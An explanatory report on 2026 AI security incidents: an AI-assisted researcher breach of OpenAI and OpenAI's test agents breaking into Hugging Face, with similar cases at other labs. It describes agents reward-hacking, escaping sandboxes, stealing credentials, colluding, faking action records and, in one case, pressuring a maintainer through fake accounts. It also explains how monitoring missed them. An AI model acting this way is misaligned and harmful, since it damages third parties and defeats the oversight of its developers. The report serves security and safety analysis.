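Hacktron had spent a few months looking for vulnerabilities at leading AI companies. OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, a discussion program whose maker also hosts the forum. This forum is separate from the staff forum that an intruder entered in 2023. Users can log in to the help forum with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could exploit this login to reach other OpenAI services, so they looked for a way to take over the forum.

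They had examined Discourse before and found it a hard target, so this time they looked at the outside components it relies on. On 23 July they noticed that the forum treated images in the iPhone's default format differently from others. These images were eventually processed by a free component called libheif, so a stranger could make libheif process a file of their choice by uploading it.

The researchers gave Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to check libheif for security problems. It found that this copy lacked some security fixes. A specially made image could overflow the memory set aside for it and let an attacker run commands on the forum's server.

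The developers of libheif had changed the faulty code the year before but hadn't described the change as a security fix. Discourse gets libheif from Debian, a version of Linux that keeps its components on older releases and copies in selected fixes, so a fix that nobody labels as important can easily be missed. The flaw was not a zero-day. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* that it entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 19 May 2026, 67 days before the attack, and that Debian was still distributing faulty versions when the attack took place.

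The second flaw was in OpenAI's own login system. When people log in to the forum with an OpenAI account, the forum receives a token that proves who they are. The token should have worked only there, but a mistake in the settings let whoever controlled the forum use it to get into the same person's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. The researchers took over several accounts belonging to OpenAI employees who logged in this way. One employee's Codex had access to OpenAI's code on GitHub, and the researchers used it to reach the company's main repository.

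The whole attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers got from control of the forum to the repository in at most ten and a half hours, and spent part of that time writing to OpenAI about what they had found.

### One day between two models

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the researchers used Opus 4.8 to build an exploit that worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on the real one. The real forum placed its data at random locations in memory, the same kind of standard defence that stopped most of the successful exploits in ExploitGym. The next day Anthropic released Opus 5, which quickly found a way round the defence. Deutscher dates this to June, but Hacktron's hour-by-hour timeline puts it in July. By 6 a.m. UTC on Saturday 25 July, the researchers had administrator rights on the forum.

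Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, calls the episode a case study in how fast AI is advancing. For this one target, AI's ability to get past the defences did change overnight. If OpenAI had tested its forum on the Thursday with the model the researchers were using, it could have concluded that the memory defence was good enough, which would no longer have been true by Saturday. Attackers can get a new model on the day of its release, so a company may not have time to repeat its tests before they use it.

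The case is weak evidence about the general pace, though. Opus 5 started where Opus 4.8 had stopped, with a known flaw and a half-working exploit, and the researchers had learned from a day of failure. They didn't give Opus 4.8 the same extra time to see whether it could finish the exploit too. Exploits also tend to either work or fail, so a slightly better model can look much better if it succeeds where the previous one just fell short. Hacktron also sells AI-assisted security testing, so it had good reason to publicise a success, and researchers seldom write up the companies they failed to get into.

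Pedhapati's earlier attack on Discord's browser offers a rough comparison. It took about a week and 1,765 requests to Claude, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, while Cornelißen says that Opus 5 built the forum exploit in hours. But browsers have much stronger protections than most image software, so comparing the two times doesn't give a rate of progress. The title of Hacktron's April article predicted that the next model wouldn't need Pedhapati at all, but in July people still had to choose the target and work out why it was worth attacking.

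Hacktron had also reported in April that smaller models, run repeatedly, can find flaws in most applications more cheaply than the largest ones. This is compatible with what happened in July. Repetition helps with finding flaws because a second scan may notice something the first one missed, but the memory defence was a single obstacle, and running Opus 4.8 again might have made no difference.

### What the researchers reached

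The researchers could have gone much further, because each stolen account might also have given them access to the employee's email and work chat. To prove their access, they had an employee's Codex open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal repository. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. *Hacking OpenAI* says that the researchers chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive, and that they stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July.

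Only OpenAI's records could show exactly what the researchers opened. But their claim is easy to believe, because they had reported the forum break-in hours earlier and knew OpenAI could check its logs.

A thief would have had no reason to stop. Deutscher cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Model weights aren't usually kept in a code repository, so a thief would probably have left without a finished model but could still have taken the methods for building one, the kind of loss Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about in 2023.

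The attack took three researchers three days, or about nine days of work in total. That is well within the second class on RAND's scale, which covers a capable individual working for several weeks. The total leaves out the months Hacktron had already spent studying AI companies, but even with those included, the effort was far smaller than that of a state operation.

*Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, as saying that anyone can use these tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. "Anyone" is an exaggeration, because a beginner with the same subscription would probably not have guessed that a help forum could lead to source code. Fredrikson is more convincing when he adds that OpenAI hadn't been careless about security lately, so the same thing could happen to other companies.

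### Permission and payment

The attack was only partly authorised, though people often describe it as authorised research. OpenAI runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities if they follow its rules, and Сизов describes the attack as part of this programme. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September, but pointed out that the money was for the flaw in OpenAI's own login system and that its rules had "explicitly excluded" testing of the forum. The researchers had also entered employees' accounts after sending their first report, to show how serious the problem was.

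The exclusion is sensible because the forum runs on another company's servers, and OpenAI can't easily give strangers permission to break into them. But criminals don't follow bounty rules, so a system that honest researchers must leave alone is a good place for them to look. Researchers who obeyed the rules could have studied OpenAI's login system, but they would have struggled to prove that the mistake mattered without control of the forum.

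The researchers filed a report and also contacted friends at OpenAI directly. About 14 hours after the report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side. Hacktron's timeline mentions no alarm at OpenAI before the report, although the researchers wouldn't necessarily have known of one.

In November, OpenAI raised its highest reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than 26 times what Hacktron received. A few days later, OpenAI announced that Hacktron would help it test the connections between its systems and outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). The forum login was one such connection.

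Discourse replied to Hacktron on the Sunday, had a fix ready on the Monday and published a warning on the Tuesday. It also put image processing in a sandbox, so a future flaw in an image component should give an attacker much less access. Discourse updated the forums it hosts, but organisations that run their own copies had to rebuild them, because an ordinary update could leave the old libheif in place.

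Many of them may not know that they use libheif. Hacktron has since traced it to software at companies including Slack, Meta and GitHub, in a project called HEIF Heist.

### Which steps needed AI

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argues that the headlines gave Claude too much credit. In Trent's view, an AI model helped write one exploit, while people chose the target, found the weak point and walked through a login flaw that OpenAI had left open. Taking the attack apart mostly supports this:

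| Step | Who did it | Could an expert have done it without AI? | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspecting that the forum could lead to OpenAI accounts | The researchers | Yes | Nothing, since it was only an idea |
| Noticing the unusual route for iPhone images | The researchers | Yes | Refusing that type of image |
| Finding the missing fix | Opus 4.8 | Yes, by comparing versions of libheif | Installing the fix |
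| Getting past the forum's memory defence | Opus 5 | Yes, but probably in days or weeks | A sandbox around image processing |
| Going from the forum to ChatGPT accounts | The researchers | Yes | Login tokens that work only on the forum |
| Opening the code repository | The researchers, using the employee's Codex | Yes, with the employee's access | A fresh identity check before Codex opens internal code |

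Trent slightly understates Claude's role, because Opus 4.8 also spotted that the fix was missing. But none of the steps strictly needed AI. Specialists were getting around random memory placement long before language models could write code.

It is less clear whether a specialist would have bothered. The researchers found the login mistake only after they had taken control of the forum, and until then they were working on a hunch. A team without AI might have had to spend weeks on a difficult exploit and gained only control of a help forum, so most teams would probably have looked for an easier target.

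PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, made a similar point two days after the break-in, about an attack on the code-hosting program GitLab. An AI system had found the original flaws, but people still did much of the work needed to take control of the server with them. PentesterLab suggested that with AI, it takes less effort to keep working on awkward flaws that attackers would once have abandoned. The most plausible account of Claude's role at OpenAI is similar: it reduced the effort enough to make a long shot worth trying. It is therefore becoming riskier for defenders to leave a flaw alone because it looks too tedious to exploit.

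Trent regards the failures as basic ones that a competent security team should have prevented. That criticism is fair for the login system but rather harsh for libheif, because libheif's developers hadn't labelled their fix as a security fix and OpenAI didn't run the server. Installing the fix would have blocked this route, but the researchers could have kept looking for another flaw in the forum.

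Correcting the login settings would have done more, because it would have protected employees' accounts from anyone who took over the forum, with or without AI. This was also the only fix OpenAI could make alone, and the company made it within a day of hearing about the problem.

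## How did AI agents under test at OpenAI come to break into Hugging Face?

AI agents that OpenAI was testing copied source code from Hugging Face twelve days before Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's source code. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were taking a hacking test and broke into the company while looking for ways to cheat on it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. It also let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning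 and collaboration*.

### A test that some agents could not pass

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must capture a secret "flag" by exploiting a particular vulnerability. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on it. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. As usual for this test, OpenAI had switched off the filters it applies for customers.

About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

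Some of the tasks were impossible, because it is hard to know in advance whether an attacker can use a particular flaw to take control of anything. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any model. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's makers, who think that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible with the intended flaw. Both figures could be right if models solved some of those tasks by using a different flaw.

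About 1,200 agents found that they could communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, many about ways to cheat. Agents with hopeless tasks were the most likely to look for a way around them. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without hacking anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, so they expected an AI judge to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had left this check out of its version, but the agents didn't know that, and hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the judge.

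This search led them to Hugging Face. One agent noticed that the site hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test, and suggested that the others look for a login. The agents reasoned that such records might reveal how the judge worked.

### From leaked keys to private code

On 8 July, agents got out of their test environment and onto the public internet.

Two days later, one of the agents found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The keys belonged to ordinary users and let the agents upload files as those users could.

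Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that people upload, so that visitors can preview them. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that used a flaw in this processing to expose some of the system's settings, including keys to Hugging Face's internal services. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw to run their own commands. They eventually ran code on 41 "dataset server workers", the software units that do this processing. Several workers can share one machine, so the number of physical servers may have been smaller.

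In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together). They did this partly by stealing the credential for a shared account, which had full administrator rights because of an old mistake, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The criminals in the invented example at the start exploited a similar mistake.

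The agents then used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network, where they could reach 181 devices. They also took keys to its staff messaging system and its cloud accounts. Shortly after midnight on 13 July, they downloaded four private code repositories. An agent also changed one private repository and proposed adding its change to the main code, but the proposal was closed without taking effect.

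noze gives the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparing the attack from outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Searching for information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Getting in and gaining administrator rights |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen keys |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, until Hugging Face cut off access |

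The total of about 17,600 actions is a minimum because the company reconstructed them from logs on one outside machine the agents had used, according to its explanation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That machine ran an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. Modal said nobody had compromised its own platform. The agents also stored files in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

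Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions. It found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. A criminal with the same administrator rights could have done much more damage, for example by hiding malicious code in files that thousands of companies download. The agents had no use for that, and their narrow aim probably protected Hugging Face's users more than its defences did.

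The attack had also begun to fade before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those that had been assigning work to the others. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but do not know what it was. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI did this to stop the attack, because nobody there knew about it yet.

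### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had a good chance to prevent the attack on 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and took it down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' keys, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

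OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not realise that agents were communicating, or how much this mattered. Its staff seem to have treated the episode as an ordinary security problem, to be solved by finding the vulnerability and fixing it. That works fairly well against outside intruders, but here the intruders were agents that OpenAI itself restarted, with the same hopeless tasks and the same reasons to look for another vulnerability.

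Hugging Face also missed signals. Several of its security systems detected parts of the attack while it was under way, noze reports, but the company did not raise the priority of the alerts or connect them in time. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The agents also encoded their data and sent it through well-known public websites, which attract little suspicion. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken.

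Hugging Face's alert system, which uses language models to sort real threats from noise, eventually connected the signals. The company removed the intruders on 13 July and publicly disclosed the breach three days later. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model they ran on or who was behind them.

OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

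At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, agents in another ExploitGym run set off an alert inside OpenAI. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a third model, also unreleased, and had picked up material that the earlier agents left behind.

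While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because an intruder had stolen them. OpenAI learned from this that its agents were responsible for the break-in, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public the next day.

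#### What outsiders found later

The agents had been misbehaving since May. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get the files, but failed. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing protein file used an exposed Hugging Face key to look for it. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.

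In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller reported that the activity of 13 May had gone further. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) describes agents hijacking user accounts and testing the site for vulnerabilities. 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026) adds that the agents took over two accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Neither Wiedermann-Moeller nor OpenAI found that this probing was part of the July attack, and there is no evidence that it enabled the agents to break in.

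Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this behaviour in May. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the events of 13 May and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the new findings. The report mentions a stolen key and a search for a file on that date, but not a second account or malformed files. OpenAI also concedes in the report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

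Researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, a site that hosts free components for the Ruby programming language. In *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that in May the agents flooded the site with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys. 凤凰网 cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's staff did not realise their own AI was responsible until the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

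OpenAI responded that the agents had been working on benign tasks, a description that would also cover filling in a spreadsheet. This is hardly reassuring, because it means agents sometimes attacked computer systems even when nobody had set them a hacking problem. Attorneys general from 15 US states have asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

### Similar cases at other organisations

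After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test runs. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the settings had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

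Anthropic put only part of the blame on the settings. The models had found evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) covers Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) covers Google's.

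The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 in July, with internet access and without its hacking safeguards, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

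These incidents had different causes. In Anthropic's four cases, the barrier between the test and the internet was missing, and the models had been given a false description of where they were. Correct settings would have prevented all four. OpenAI had barriers, but its agents deliberately got past them, and their reasoning shows they knew Hugging Face was off limits. At the UK institute, the model already had internet access and misused it. So the fact that a model entered a company's systems during a test doesn't show whether the testers or the model went wrong.

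The institute also tested whether a misunderstanding could explain the model's attacks. It replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. At least for Mythos 5, this weakens the more innocent explanation of Anthropic's cases, that the models attacked because they thought they were in a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may behave differently outside a test.

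The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. That total includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so it isn't a count of break-ins.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. Models like these learn by trial and error. They attempt a task, a program scores the result, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding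 systems became more common as training went on.

Tasks that couldn't be done as intended gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. This explanation fits the May incidents as well as the July ones, because the spreadsheet and protein tasks had the same problem. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks but says it trains at too large a scale to ensure that every task works, so a company can't rely on giving agents only solvable tasks to prevent such incidents.

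The agents' persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI wants models that keep working on hard problems for days, and these agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox and join the other agents. An agent that can report failure and stop has much less reason to break into anything, but a model that gives up early is less useful to customers.

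OpenAI also points to the safeguards it had left out. In a follow-up experiment, it gave models the standard instructions and software that its customers get, and found that they could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI alone. The company also runs so many tests that rare behaviour can still occur. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and it took only one to find the first flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing and share it.

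Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the influence of the group. Of the 533 agents in contact with the others during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, often without a clear idea of how it would help with their own task. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the rest. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so, and they seem to have kept cooperating in a setting where OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

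Ethical objections came up in the agents' reasoning but rarely changed what they did. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, which it considered social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered warning a person, but none did. One dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't its task, and another noted that it had no user to tell. A simple way to report a problem might have helped a little, although the agents that thought of reporting did not look for one.

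Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events of early July support this view, because after OpenAI closed one way out of its test environment, the agents found another within days.

### Where OpenAI and the investigators differ

OpenAI says that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion from its logs. Wijk and colleagues think that most of them wanted information about the judge. Of 100 agents they examined that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring worked, and about 30 to find solutions or records of other attempts. The exact numbers are uncertain, because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had little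 time to check the results. But the agents' other projects were also mostly about fooling the judge, which makes this account more convincing than OpenAI's. On this account, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. Telling the agents truthfully how OpenAI would score them might have, but it would also have shown them how easy it was to cheat.

The two reports also disagree about whether the attack worked. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. The agents did obtain private test files, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack produced nothing useful for tricking the judge, and many agents stopped running before they could submit an answer.

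A more worrying disagreement is about whether the agents falsified records of their own actions. Agents found ways to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, about 7%. Both statements can be true if the monitors use different logs from the ones in the transcripts, but neither report says that they do. The fakes were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated judge. OpenAI and the investigators both found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. But if a later model became better at faking results, the company testing it might not be able to trust its own records of what the model had done.

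OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that took a rare combination of events. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Agents had been attacking systems to get round impossible tasks since May, and OpenAI had overlooked some of this activity. The underlying behaviour was therefore not rare, though the exact combination of events may well have been.

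The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, also has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They read most of the material with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that nobody should call such a report independent.

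That goes too far, because the investigators published several findings that contradict OpenAI's account, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important except in the places they mark. Still, Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text. Their agreement with OpenAI also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards work, so the public has only OpenAI's word on both.

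## What separates an AI-enabled attack from an ordinary security failure?

Most AI-enabled attacks exploit the same kinds of mistakes as ordinary ones, but faster and more cheaply. The attack on Hugging Face also differed more fundamentally, because no person decided that it should happen.

### Three breaches side by side

The table compares the theft from Mercor, in which nobody has reported any use of AI, with Hacktron's AI-assisted break-in at OpenAI and the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

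| | Mercor, March 2026 (ordinary) | OpenAI, July 2026 (AI-assisted) | Hugging Face, July 2026 (agent-run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What let the intruder in | Malicious code in a trusted component | A missing fix, and login tokens that worked too widely | Leaked keys, flaws in dataset processing and an over-powerful shared account |
| Who decided to attack | Criminals | Three researchers | No person |
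| How fast | Unknown | At most 10.5 hours from the forum to the source code | Under 13 hours from the first worker to administrator rights |
| How widely | Anyone who installed either bad release of LiteLLM was at risk | One company | About 700 agents against one company, with outsiders' accounts used on the way |
| Cost to the attacker | Unknown | About nine days of work, plus the use of Claude | Unpublished |
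| Traces | Malicious code in public releases | The researchers' own report | At least 17,600 actions, plus the agents' written reasoning |
| Who is responsible | The criminals, though people whose data leaked have sued Mercor | The researchers, who had permission for only part of it | Disputed |

An attack can be fast even when people direct it. The researchers moved about as fast as the agents, although the two routes were too different for a precise comparison. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters, who set their agent's goal themselves, took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

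A criminal who spends two days on a victim and finds only test files will probably move on to a richer one. But nobody chose to launch the attack by OpenAI's agents. They were running on a testing budget, and nobody was weighing that expense against what the attack might bring in.

### The argument that little is new

Several security specialists who studied Hugging Face's timeline were unimpressed by the attack. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar, who called the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". The agents used old techniques, and most of their actions failed. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who researches AI and security at Georgetown University, said that some of the outside accounts the agents used had been left unsecured.

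The security company Bitdefender blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its test properly and objects to news reports about an AI "going rogue". Elastic, which sells software for detecting intruders, says that existing rules for spotting a compromised server still apply. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in its technical report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but do make attackers significantly more capable.

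The sceptics' comparison to an open front door fits Hugging Face's systems better than OpenAI's. The agents escaped their sandbox by finding and using zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. The method was familiar, since human specialists find zero-days too, but it took more than using an obvious opening.

### The argument that something is new

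Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the attack one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. That understates AI's role in earlier attacks, since Claude had already done 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. OpenAI claims more narrowly that the Hugging Face attack was the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, and argues that companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

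The agents shared what they found quickly. After one of them made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its settings, agents working on other tasks did the same, and one posted a stolen key for the rest to use. One agent coordinated much of the work, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also say that agents used agreed words such as HOLD and VETO to manage their joint work.

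Later agents could also use what earlier ones had learned. OpenAI deleted the agents' message board in early July, but agents soon built a new one out of folder names, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) describes. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights.

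They were also good at combining things that look harmless separately. In one case, agents had a public screenshot service open a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the data from the screenshot. Someone reviewing the service's security might not have thought of that.

Agents can seem tireless partly because there are many of them. The Next Web describes one attacker making 17,600 attempts in four and a half days without a pause, but its article appeared before Wijk and colleagues reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

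The total comes to about 160 actions an hour. A person doing one action a minute, eight hours a day, would need 37 working days to match that total, and ten people would need less than four. RAND's third class of attacker has ten professionals, so a large criminal group could have kept up with the recorded part of the attack. But the true number of actions was higher, and few criminals would have paid ten people to look for information about how a test was scored.

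### Would ordinary good practice have stopped them?

One way to judge between the two arguments is to ask whether measures that specialists have recommended for years would have stopped the breaches described so far. A single measure would have stopped many of them, such as a password on DeepSeek's database, fewer permissions for Cline's agent or narrower login tokens for OpenAI's forum.

No one has published how intruders got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023, reached Hugging Face's stored keys in 2024 or breached the three inference providers, so outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of those cases.

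Good security practice can help spread malicious updates. LiteLLM's maintainers were right to run a security scanner on their code, but attackers had tampered with the scanner. In May 2026, another supply-chain attack, on the software project TanStack, reached OpenAI through a routine installation, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Just Got Hit by a Supply Chain Attack*. A company that installs every release immediately gets both security fixes and malicious releases early. Waiting a few days before installing anything that isn't a security fix would avoid many of these attacks. The tampered version of Cline, for example, was available for only about eight hours.

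Good security practice would probably have contained the break-in at Hugging Face but not prevented it. The company could not fix flaws in its dataset processing that it hadn't found, but if it had limited the shared account's rights and acted on the alerts, the agents would probably have got little further than the machines that process datasets.

OpenAI's sandbox is the hardest case, because the company did what a good security team should in early July and agents still got out again within days. Cutting the sandbox off from all outside connections, a very old precaution, would have worked. OpenAI hadn't done this earlier because some of its agents needed software packages or web pages for their tasks. After the attack, it did something close to it by removing Artifactory and at first blocking all outgoing traffic.

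Every breach with a known cause had at least one familiar remedy, which supports the sceptics. But companies have never managed to apply every remedy everywhere, and they have often avoided a breach anyway because finding one wrong setting took a skilled person's time. Agents greatly reduce the time people must spend on that search, so more of these mistakes will lead to breaches.

### When nobody chose the target

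Attacks also vary in how much of the harm a human intended, and in some cases no one intended it. The criminals in Anthropic's misuse report chose their victims and left most of the steps to an agent. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the testers intended an attack on a fictional company, but the model broke into a real company with the same name. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, the model took several hundred rows of data. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit a flaw inside the test, and the agents chose to target Hugging Face themselves. Shea-Blymyer, quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, called the OpenAI incident the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's hacking.

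Software has caused unintended damage before. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them, doing far more damage than he intended. A court still convicted him because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. The OpenAI incident differs in that nobody at the company intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

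This makes it harder for a company to judge who might attack it. Companies usually decide how much protection something needs by asking who would want it and what they would do to get it. A handful of test datasets would have been among the lowest priorities, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to reach information about that test.

For most future victims, though, speed and cost will probably matter more than the absence of intent. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told NPR that criminals and state-backed groups would have this level of capability "in a matter of months". The two OpenAI employees who presented the incident at the Black Hat security conference also expect attackers to copy it deliberately, in which case a person will have chosen the target but the agents will be just as fast.

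### Working out who did it

An agent-run attack can leave many traces and still be hard to attribute. Hugging Face sorted the actions it recovered into about 6,280 groups and described the attack as "thousands of small, automated decisions". It didn't know at first which model was used, but even that would not have identified the attacker, because many people can use GPT-5.6 Sol and anyone can download an open-weight model.

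OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing records. Both had found the same stolen keys, and Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account that the agents had used. The companies could compare records because OpenAI had called Hugging Face to warn it, which criminals don't do.

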